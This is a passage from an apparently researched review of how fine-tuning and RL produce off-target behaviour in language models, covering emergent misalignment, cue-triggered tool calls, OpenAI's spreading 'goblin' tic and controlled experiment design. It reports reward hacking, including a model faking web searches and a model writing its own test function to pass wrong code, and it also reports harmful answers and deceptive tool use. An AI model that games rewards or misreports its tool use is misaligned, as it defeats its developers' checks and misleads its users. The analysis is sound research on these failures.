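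In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether any of 29 learning-rate schedules would lead to a narrower solution, using one model and one kind of harmful data. None gave clearly better behaviour elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well. This agrees with the finding that ordinary training settings only move a model along the trade-off between the two.

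The general solution may also be easy because the model already contains most of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before the harmful training. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, whereas blocking the same number of random directions left a misalignment rate of 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model made it misaligned without any fine-tuning. Together, these results are strong evidence that the harmful training draws on something already present, at least in that model.

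Different kinds of harmful data may not all activate the same evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the same model trained instead on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered them to 1.3%.

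Li and colleagues argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured how similar the model's activations on each test prompt were to those on the training prompts. After training, the model's answers were less harmful on prompts that were less similar to the training prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the link for single prompts is probably weaker. When they instead told the original models to act evil, they found no such consistent pattern.

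Developers can push a model towards the narrow solution. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven methods and found that adding examples of good behaviour to the training data wasn't enough. Penalising the model for drifting from the original on such examples worked better than more sophisticated methods, but there was still a trade-off between alignment and the skill they wanted to teach. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, however, got its best overall results by mixing in ordinary examples, chosen because an aligned and a misaligned model differed most in perplexity on them, so the choice of good examples seems to matter a great deal.

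The format of the harmful data also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote training sets from advice into code or the reverse, keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and recommends controlling for properties such as response length. Insecure code and medical advice differ in format as well as subject, so both differences may contribute to the earlier onset with medical advice.

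## Tool calls triggered by irrelevant cues

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but gave some when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea. Harmless training data can also produce behaviour that depends on a cue. If a feature always appears in training prompts where a tool is useful, a model may learn to call the tool whenever it sees that feature. It has then learned a real pattern in its training data, rather than memorising examples or forming a general habit of calling the tool, but the feature is the wrong reason to call it.

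Relying on an irrelevant cue is usually called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned to use position instead of shape. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the positions changed. An overfitted rule would have failed even on new pictures with the same arrangement.

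### Planting a cue

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created shortcuts of this kind. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from the GSM8K tool experiment, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could call a web search tool, which helps with the factual questions, and a Python interpreter, which helps with the mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how many tools the model called. Training lasted 30 steps, or just under two passes through the questions.

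In each run, they added one cue to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. They added three search-related cues to factual questions:

- a line naming the source as "WEB_INDEX_742"
- the tag "REFERENCE"
- an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags, a format common in systems that look things up.

Three code-related cues were added to the mathematics problems: the header of a Python notebook cell, the line that normally opens a Python script, and the tag "CODE". None of them makes a tool more useful for solving the problems.

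For the test, they asked each question with and without the cue and compared how often the model called the tool that the question didn't need:

$$\Delta = \hat{\pi}(T \mid x, \text{cue}) - \hat{\pi}(T \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $T$ is the unneeded tool, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the measured rate of calling it. If the model searches the web on 3% of mathematics problems without the cue and on 23% with it, $\Delta$ is 20 percentage points.

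The wording of a cue might prompt a search even without training. To check this, Yang and colleagues trained a control arm on the same questions without cues, then tested it in the same way.

### Search cues and code cues

The search-related cues had a large effect on mathematics problems, where searching the web is no help.

| Cue on factual training questions | Mathematics test | Searches without cue (%) | Searches with cue (%) | Difference (points) | Difference in control arm (points) |
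|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-tag instruction | DeepMath | 1.7 | 23.4 | 21.7 | 1.5 |
| Answer-tag instruction | GSM8K | 0.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Web-index line | DeepMath | 2.7 | 22.6 | 19.9 | −0.3 |
| Web-index line | GSM8K | 0.9 | 40.1 | 39.2 | 1.4 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 1.8 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 1.2 | 21.3 | 20.1 | 1.4 |

(It's unclear exactly what the search rates count. The accuracy scores all fit a test of 500 questions, but a rate such as 1.7% doesn't, so the rates may be shares of something other than questions.)

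The cues barely affected the control arm, so the cue-trained models must have learned the link between cue and search during training. Without the cue, they searched about as rarely as the control arm, so training had not made them search more in general.

The code-related cues had almost no effect on factual questions, where Python was the unneeded tool. The second factual test, 2Wiki, was not in the training data.

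| Cue on mathematics training problems | Factual test | Difference in Python use (points) | Difference in control arm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook header | Natural Questions | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Notebook header | 2Wiki | −0.3 | 5.3 |
| Code tag | Natural Questions | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Code tag | 2Wiki | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Script line | Natural Questions | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Script line | 2Wiki | 4.6 | 5.3 |

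The script line seems to raise Python use by about 5 points, but it had much the same effect in the control arm, whose training data did not include it. Without that comparison, one could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a learned shortcut.

Yang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what the model learned. In the control arm, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 25% to 55%, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 56% and 58%. RL can tie a cue only to behaviour that it is reinforcing, and here it was mainly reinforcing the use of search. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment has only one task that the model learned and one that it didn't, and the two also differ in subject and tool.

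The code cues might also have failed because they matched the tool poorly, so Yang and colleagues swapped the two sets of cues. Search cues on mathematics problems still didn't produce a shortcut to Python. Code cues on factual questions raised searching on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that a cue works much better when its meaning fits the tool.

The control arm makes that conclusion less clear for DeepMath. The notebook header lowered searching by 2.2 points in the control arm but raised it by 3.5 points in the cue-trained model, so training accounts for a difference of 5.7 points. The same calculation gives 6.7 points for the reference tag, which is supposed to match the search tool. On GSM8K, the matching cues had a much larger effect than the non-matching ones. Each condition was trained with only one random seed, so these comparisons don't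 show how much the results would vary between runs.

Yang and colleagues also added the answer-tag instruction to some mathematics problems, so it no longer reliably indicated a factual question. When 80% of the questions with the cue were factual, the cue still raised searching on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run there even when the coin was later placed elsewhere. Far fewer exceptions were needed in this case, as placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The number of exceptions needed seems to depend heavily on the task.

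### Penalising unnecessary calls

Yang and colleagues then changed the reward. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call cost 0.5:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,u$$

where $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 or 0 and $u$ is the number of unnecessary calls. A correct answer with two unnecessary calls therefore earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer with none. Necessary calls earn no bonus, because a bonus might encourage the model to make more calls than it needs.

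With this reward, no cue raised searching by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy held up. But Yang and colleagues report these results only for mathematics tests, where the right number of searches is always zero, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would do equally well. Testing whether the model had learned when to search would also require its search rate and accuracy on factual questions. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach models to avoid tools.

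Whether a call is necessary also depends on the model. The judge is told to assess whether a "competent model" could answer without the tool, which may be the wrong standard for a weak one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had each model try every problem ten times without tools, and counted the tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers were correct. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B called a calculator it didn't need on 38% of problems and failed to call one it needed on 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B made unnecessary calls on 15% of problems and missed necessary ones on 39%, so a flat penalty on calls would make its more common error worse.

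### More calls than the problem needs

When a reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a correct answer reinforces a search whose result the model ignored as much as one it needed. This could train the model to call tools in response to irrelevant cues, and it could also increase tool use without any cue.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tracked growth in tool use among models that could run Python while solving mathematics problems. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded only correct final answers. The 7B model's average number of tool-call turns on AIME competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

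To judge whether the model needed that many tool calls, the researchers estimated an upper limit on the number needed, using the model before RL. They ran it 1,024 times on each problem, took roughly the largest number of calls it used to reach a correct answer, and averaged these numbers over the problems. The RL-trained models consistently exceeded this limit. However, the limit comes from a weaker model, and problems that only the RL-trained model can solve might need more calls.

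A second experiment gives better evidence. Zeng and colleagues continued training with a reward that also took 0.05 off a correct answer for each tool call. In a simplified version of their theory, where a correct answer is worth $R$ and each call costs $\lambda$, a call pays off when

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no tool}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. If there is no penalty for calls, any improvement is enough.

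| Model and reward | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K calls | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 calls | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original chat model | 60.7 | 1.5 | 10.4 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 7B, answer only | 92.3 | 2.2 | 40.0 | 4.5 | 23.3 | 8.6 |
| 7B, answer and calls | 92.4 | 0.3 | 35.8 | 2.3 | 24.2 | 2.5 |
| 32B, original chat model | 91.4 | 1.0 | 23.3 | 1.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
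| 32B, answer only | 94.1 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 3.2 | 54.7 | 4.1 |
| 32B, answer and calls | 94.9 | 0.1 | 59.2 | 1.5 | 53.3 | 1.7 |

On GSM8K, the 7B model's calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per problem with no loss of accuracy, so most of the calls had been unnecessary. The AIME results are less certain because each year's competition has only 30 problems. Training with the new reward also used larger groups of answers per question, which may have contributed.

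The table also shows that a reward for correct answers alone doesn't always lead to overuse. After that training, the 32B model made fewer calls than the original chat model on GSM8K and more on the harder AIME problems, which is roughly what one would want. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), which studied models that use tools to examine images, standard RL drove tool use towards zero while accuracy improved. Under an answer-only reward, the number of calls can drift, and the direction seems to depend on the model and the task. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) also names this kind of reward as a possible cause of wasted calls, but notes that proving it would take matched training runs that differ only in the reward.

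Some of the overuse was there before RL. With Python available, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made about one call per GSM8K problem, whether or not it could usually solve the problem without tools.

### Tests that share the cue

Suppose Yang and colleagues had tested their models only on new questions built like the training set, with the cue on every factual question and on no mathematics problem. A model that searches because of the cue would behave just like one that searches because the question calls for a fact. Its training and test scores would match, so the generalisation gap would be close to zero. Researchers can detect the shortcut only by adding the cue to a mathematics problem or removing it from a factual question.

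Checking the final answers wouldn't reliably expose it either. With the web-index line, searches on GSM8K rose from under 1% to 40%, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%, although it made no difference to the control arm.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues found a similar effect with sentence structure in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts, using one sentence pattern for each type of fact, such as which country a place is in. The 7B model scored 0.92 on the trained wording and 0.91 when synonyms replaced some of the words, so it hadn't just memorised the wording. The scores fell to 0.51 and 0.43 when the same facts appeared in a sentence pattern used for another type.

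Researchers often test whether models ignore irrelevant tools by pairing each request with a random tool, but this can miss wrong calls triggered by a match between the tool's input fields and the details in the request. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that five models called randomly chosen tools less than 0.2% of the time. They then chose irrelevant tools whose input fields matched the request. For example, a user asks whether a game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool checks Nintendo games by title and region. The models called these tools in up to 41.9% of cases. Replacing one of the matching fields with an unrelated one reduced the calls by 58% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in another model, which is good evidence that the match was a cause.

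This may affect the results of the distractor condition in Yin and colleagues' test. Their mathematics-trained model entered the name of a project timeline as the name of a vehicle route, the kind of mistake that a matching field can cause. They don't report how well their irrelevant tools fitted the requests, so it is unclear how much of the distractor rate comes from such matches.

Models can also learn shortcuts that nobody deliberately put in the training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched released models for ordinary behaviours that appear in the wrong context. Given a list of everyday suggestions such as "If it's sunny, go for a walk", GPT-5.1 wrote a Python program, apparently because of the repeated "if". They traced several such failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to accidental patterns in its supervised fine-tuning examples.

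### When training contains no tools

Yang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both gave their models tools during training. Their experiments help explain when a trained habit of calling tools is triggered and why it can grow beyond what the task needs, but not how training on mathematics alone changes tool use. Yin and colleagues' GSM8K model had no tools during training, so no cue in its prompts could have become linked to a successful call.

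A cue could still have become linked to something else that the GSM8K training did reward, such as always giving a final answer. One possible cue is the distractor prompt's instruction to put the answer in a LaTeX box. Rerunning the distractor requests without that instruction, on the model before and after mathematics training, would show how much of the rise in the distractor condition depends on it.

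## A reward for one chat personality that spread to others

Yang and colleagues' models learned to search the web when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. A model can also show a behaviour without a cue, even if training rewarded it only when the cue was present. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this in ChatGPT. A reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures, and these metaphors also became more common when the personality was not in use.

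### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1 and users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be added to a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no underlying rates, so both words may still have been rare.

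The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and creature words were especially common among users of the Nerdy personality. That setting adds a system prompt telling the model that it is "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with the personality as without it:

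$$\frac{0.667 / 0.025}{0.333 / 0.975} \approx 78$$

OpenAI points out that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the prompt also asks for playful language, which might have led the model to mention goblins more often even if no reward had favoured them.

To check the rewards, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model wrote during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. (This percentage requires at least 21 datasets. With exactly 21, 16 or more would favour creatures by chance only about 1% of the time.) OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, so it is unclear how strongly the reward pushed the model towards mentioning creatures.

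This explained why the model mentioned goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but not why it mentioned them elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

We would expect equal proportional increases if training raised the word's score by the same amount in every context. A model converts a score $z$ into a probability proportional to $e^z$, so adding $\delta$ to the score of a rare word multiplies its probability by about $e^\delta$. With $\delta = 1.1$, a probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes 3 in 1,000, and a probability of 1 in 100,000 becomes 3 in 100,000. The second change is tiny in absolute terms, but users of a product as large as ChatGPT could notice it.

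OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. Memorisation doesn't explain it, because the model mentioned goblins in new conversations, under prompts where the reward was never given. The model learned what the reward favoured, so the original fault was in the reward.

"Calculator hacking" also first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward. Training may therefore have reinforced the faulty tool use directly, without any transfer from another task.

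### Shared weights or recycled text

The goblins could have reached ordinary conversations in two ways. Training under the Nerdy prompt could have affected answers elsewhere because the weights are shared. The goblins could also have spread through the training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for SFT, so a later model can learn to mention goblins from an earlier model's answers.

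OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop and searched GPT-5.5's SFT data for signs of it. It found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these examples came from answers written under the Nerdy prompt.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Recycled text could explain this, but so could the faulty reward, which may still have been in use because OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. The fixes don't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI also added an instruction not to mention such creatures "unless it is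 absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

The mention rates that OpenAI tracked during training are better evidence for shared weights. If they came from a single RL run with no SFT in the middle, answers from that run could not have become SFT examples before the rates rose. But OpenAI doesn't say which run they came from. Another reward in the same training could also have favoured mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations, especially if OpenAI had built that reward from preference data that already contained them.

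OpenAI could help settle this by training a model with the Nerdy reward, keeping its answers out of all later SFT and preference data, and counting how often it mentions goblins without the Nerdy prompt. If the mentions became as common as before, shared weights would be enough to explain the spread. If they increased only under the prompt, the spread would depend on the recycled text. OpenAI would have to exclude all the model's answers, not just those with creature words, because Engels and Nanda found that a behaviour can survive the removal of its most obvious examples.

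### A controlled version

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, came close to such a run, but with SFT and small open models. They had Qwen3-4B write answers that mentioned goblins, trained models on these answers under one system prompt, and tested the models under others. They never used the trained models' own answers as training data.

After training with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the share of answers that mentioned goblins was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others, so the habit stayed largely confined to it. The habit spread much further when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3-4B then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

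Zhao and colleagues suggest that all of a model's personas share a default persona, and that a habit spreads when training changes this shared part. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's activations from their values without one. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, habits trained under prompts that moved the activations further tended to spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

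Earlier training also made a large difference. The table shows how often models mentioned goblins, averaged over three system prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the chosen system prompt (%) | Under other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| With the chosen system prompt | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Without a system prompt, then with the chosen one | 72.8 | 68.0 |

The first round of training alone produced a rate of 46.4%, which accounts for part of the 68.0% in the last row. The second round added 21.6 points under other prompts, whereas the same training on an untouched model produced a rate of only 0.4%. If training on recycled text had already led OpenAI's models to mention goblins in ordinary conversations, the effect of later rewards under the Nerdy prompt might have spread more easily, and the two routes could have reinforced each other.

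The 0.4% figure is consistent with OpenAI's account. In that experiment, goblins were about 160 times as common under the trained prompt as under others, compared with about 78 times in ChatGPT. In both cases, the habit appeared mostly under one prompt and spread slightly to others. OpenAI looked at relative growth, which makes a small spread easier to see.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model get full marks for a wrong solution by writing its own test function. The training prompt described an expert Python programmer. Averaged over three runs, the trained model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of responses under that prompt, 41.8% without a system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. So behaviour learned through RL can spread to other prompts even without recycled text. Mentions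 of goblins might spread less easily, because every programming problem mentioned the test function, while goblins are relevant to few ordinary conversations.

Zhao and colleagues then penalised the model for drifting from the original, but only on responses without a system prompt. Exploitation fell to at most 0.2% under all four test prompts, including the training prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training.

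### Rewarding good behaviour

A reward can also have off-target effects that developers want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues studied this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations that tested these traits in 12 domains, including health, law and education. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response.

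They replaced 5% of the usual RL data with these conversations and compared the result with a baseline trained only on the usual data. Both models started from the same point and used the same amount of compute. On new conversations of the same kind, the model trained with them scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. Further runs changed the domains or the reward.

| What replaced 5% of the data | Evaluations | Result compared with the baseline |
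|---|---|---|
| Conversations from all 12 domains | 53 on alignment, safety and health | Better on 44, significantly on 30; significantly worse on 3 |
| Health conversations only | 19 outside health | Better on 17, significantly on 14; significantly worse on 1 |
| Conversations without health or science | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those of the 12-domain model |
| Conversations from all 12 domains, with a reward for general helpfulness | 10 on alignment and health | No significant improvement |

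With the original trait reward, the model improved significantly on seven of the ten evaluations in the last row. The conversations were the same, so the reward must account for the difference. The goblin investigation lacked this kind of control. Capability didn't decline either. For example, the GPQA score was 76.2%, compared with 71.5% for the baseline.

The health-only model scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. Its gain on a general misalignment test, from 0.840 to 0.877, could be due to chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues were initially surprised that the improvements spread beyond health, and they compare this to emergent misalignment in the opposite direction. They didn't repeat the health-only run with a reward for general helpfulness, so some of the model's improvement could come from the extra health conversations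 rather than the reward.

Some of the gains in the 12-domain model came from refusing more often. On the alignment evaluations, it refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that neither model refused, the 12-domain model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average. But seven of the 20 measured traits it had been trained on. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and it was close to zero for scheming and for deception in the model's written reasoning.

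The rate of misaligned behaviour on a test of deceptive tool use was 67.8%, against 91.3% for the baseline, although the added data did not specifically reward good behaviour with tools. This is roughly the reverse of what Yin and colleagues found after mathematics training. Refusals on this test rose from 14.5% to 30.6%, which probably explains part of the improvement. Where neither model refused, the score still improved, from 0.050 to 0.122.

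Training a model towards a beneficial trait can also strengthen harmful ones. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompts, SFT and RL to strengthen each of 24 traits separately in three models. Other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the target. SFT towards cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations, and SFT towards virtue ethics made them more spiteful, by 0.56. Each combination of trait, method and model was run only once, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The side effects of SFT and RL were moderately correlated (0.42), so a trait that is safe to teach with one method may have unwanted effects with the other.

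## Designing an experiment that separates the explanations

In all eight cases, what researchers could conclude depended on what they compared the trained model with. The table sets out those comparisons.

| Case | Training | Off-target change | Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tools (Yin and colleagues) | RL on school mathematics | More invented tools | Training data without tools | Over-specialisation to tool data as the full cause | Over-specialisation to mathematics, forgetting, transfer |
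| Unanswerable questions (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Reasoning training of chat models | Fewer abstentions | The chat model behind each reasoning model | Differences in architecture or pretraining | The problems, the long solutions or weakened chat training |
| Broad tests (Huan and colleagues) | SFT or RL on mathematics | Losses after SFT, mostly gains after RL | Same base model and problems for both | Mathematics problems as a sufficient cause of the losses | Stopping too early, answer format, single behaviours hidden by averages |
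| Repeated solutions (Sheikh) | SFT on the same texts about eight times | Reasoning breaks in later training | New solutions to the same problems | Having few problems | Why the weights are fragile |
| Another model's answers (May 2026 experiments) | SFT on a teacher's chat answers | Lower mathematics scores | Retraining on the student's own chat answers | Permanent loss of ability, in most students | Which feature of the answers does the damage |
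| Insecure code (Betley and colleagues; Schreiber and Goldstein) | SFT on flawed code | Harmful answers to ordinary questions | Secure code for the same tasks | Fine-tuning on code in general | How much depends on late training |
| Irrelevant cues (Yang and colleagues) | RL with search and Python | Needless searches when a cue appears | Same training without the cue | The wording of the cue as the full cause | Whether cues matter when training has no tools |
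| Goblins (OpenAI) | RL reward for one personality | Goblins in ordinary chats | Mention rates with and without the personality | A general internet trend | Shared weights or recycled text |

The mathematics and tool-use case has one of the weaker controls, because Yin and colleagues did not train a second model on mathematics in a way that could separate the remaining explanations.

### Testing at increasing distances from the training data

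One way to separate the explanations is to use a ladder of held-out distributions. This is a series of test sets that starts with new items of the trained kind and ends with unrelated tasks. For a model trained on GSM8K, it could consist of:

1. new GSM8K problems
2. harder competition problems
3. word problems with a missing number
4. factual questions with no known answer
5. requests for missing tools
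6. translation.

Memorisation predicts a drop in performance as soon as the problems are new. Over-specialisation predicts better performance near the top of this list and worse performance further down, especially where the trained answer format doesn't fit. Forgetting predicts worse performance on many old skills, probably including translation. A transferred habit of always answering should affect how the model handles the three kinds of request it ought to decline, but not its translation.

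These test sets also differ in difficulty, format and answer length, so a low score on one of them may be unrelated to its distance from the training data. Ordering the sets by distance is also a matter of judgement. Li and colleagues' method helps by measuring distance as the similarity of the model's activations before training. The model's score before fine-tuning also needs room to rise or fall, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the distractor requests didn't have.

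### Changing one part of the training

Removing a suspected domain from the training data shows whether the effect depends on it. If the effect persists, over-specialisation to that domain can't be the whole explanation, though the domain may still add to the effect when present. Forgetting and transfer both remain possible. The remaining data can also contain weaker signs of the same behaviour, which may be why Engels and Nanda's models kept the behaviour after the obvious examples were removed.

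A matched control arm changes one factor and keeps the rest of the training the same. If two arms train for equally long on different content, overtraining alone should damage both, while transfer should damage only the arm whose content teaches the habit. But changing one factor often changes another. When Yin and colleagues removed the reasoning step from their tool training, the model also learned much less. Mixing in clean data is not always a neutral control either. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean, contrasting examples can bring out a hidden behaviour that the poisoned examples barely produced alone.

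Comparing repeated texts with fresh ones, as Sheikh did, can also separate repetition from transfer. If the model has learned a habit that all the texts share, both arms should change. The comparison works only if the arms without repetition behave alike. In one of Sheikh's harshest tests, which trained a new adapter on puzzles with bare answers, the model trained repeatedly on the same texts lost 10.5 points more than the model trained on them once. But the model trained on fresh solutions, also without repetition, lost 23.5 points less than the model trained once. Something other than repetition therefore made a large difference, and Sheikh drew no conclusion about repetition from that test.

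### Following a model during and after training

Plotting the target score and the off-target behaviour at each checkpoint shows when each changed. If the off-target behaviour starts to change while the target score is still rising, that is evidence against overtraining as the cause, but the change could still come from forgetting, over-specialisation or transfer.

A target score can stop rising while the model is still learning, as may have happened with insecure code. Many training schedules also lower the learning rate towards zero, so an off-target curve can flatten only because the weights have almost stopped changing. If researchers pick the checkpoint that looks best on the curve, they should test it again on new requests, because part of its good result may be luck.

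Training each arm with several random seeds shows how much a result varies between runs. This doesn't separate the explanations by itself, but without it a difference between two arms could be due to chance. In Sheikh's repeat runs, the effect kept the same direction but varied in size. Changing only the seed can also understate the variation, because the data stays the same. In Sheikh's first run, training on a different set of repeated solutions cut the extra loss in the instruction stress test from 36.2 points to 12.6.

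Recovery training helps distinguish a suppressed ability from a forgotten one, but a quick recovery can mislead when the recovery data differs superficially from the earlier data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a small number of good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the content, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Giving the original model and the control arms the same recovery training would help show the effect of the recovery data alone.

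### A joint test of gains and losses

A claim like "better reasoning causes more hallucination" has two parts, and a good experiment has to establish both in the same comparison. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues set out a criterion for this, which they call the matched joint adverse-effect test. Let $\Delta R$ be the change in reasoning ability and $\Delta F$ the change in factual reliability, each measured as the treated model minus the control. Higher is better for both. The test asks whether

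$$D = \mathbf{1}\left[\Delta R > \delta_R \;\text{ and }\; \Delta F < -\delta_F\right]$$

equals 1, which it does when both conditions hold. The margins $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest gain and loss that matter, and researchers must choose them before the evaluation.

Both changes also have to be statistically secure. Suppose the margins are 2 points for reasoning and 5 for reliability, and a model gains 6 points in reasoning, with an interval from 4 to 8. If its reliability changes by −12 points, with an interval from −16 to −8, it meets the criterion. If the change is −7, with an interval from −11 to −3, it doesn't, because the true loss could be smaller than 5 points. (These numbers are invented, and the two intervals have to hold jointly at the chosen confidence level.)

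A training experiment must also start both arms from the same model, keep the other training choices the same, and use the same questions and evaluators. Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources and found none that met the criterion, even without the requirements for margins and for reporting uncertainty.

A study can fail Yu and colleagues' test because it changed several things at once, even if the harm it observed was real, so failing doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless. For example, Yao and colleagues compared 12 separately trained systems and found better factual accuracy with some training recipes and worse with others, but the data, rewards and optimisers varied together. Kaishen Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3 with thinking on and off, which keeps the weights fixed, but the prompts and text generation settings also differed. Yu and colleagues describe their result as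 a finding about design and reporting, and say that failing the test leaves the trade-off unresolved. They also note that they judged whole sources, not individual experiments, and that their collection isn't exhaustive.

The two models that Yin and colleagues trained on tool tasks, one with reasoning and one without, come fairly close to this standard. But the reward measures success at using tools, not reasoning in general, and there was one run per arm. The GSM8K run is further from it, because comparing that run with the untrained model could at most show the effect of the whole training, not the contribution of reasoning.

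Yu and colleagues also describe a test that has yet to be done of whether rewards favour answering over abstaining. Researchers would randomly assign different rewards to copies of one model, keeping the data, compute and evaluation the same. They would then count hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary refusals on the same questions, using several random seeds.

### A proposed experiment on mathematics and tools

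The design proposed below extends this idea to the GSM8K result. Every arm starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Yin and colleagues used, and trains with GRPO for the same number of steps.

| Arm | Training | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
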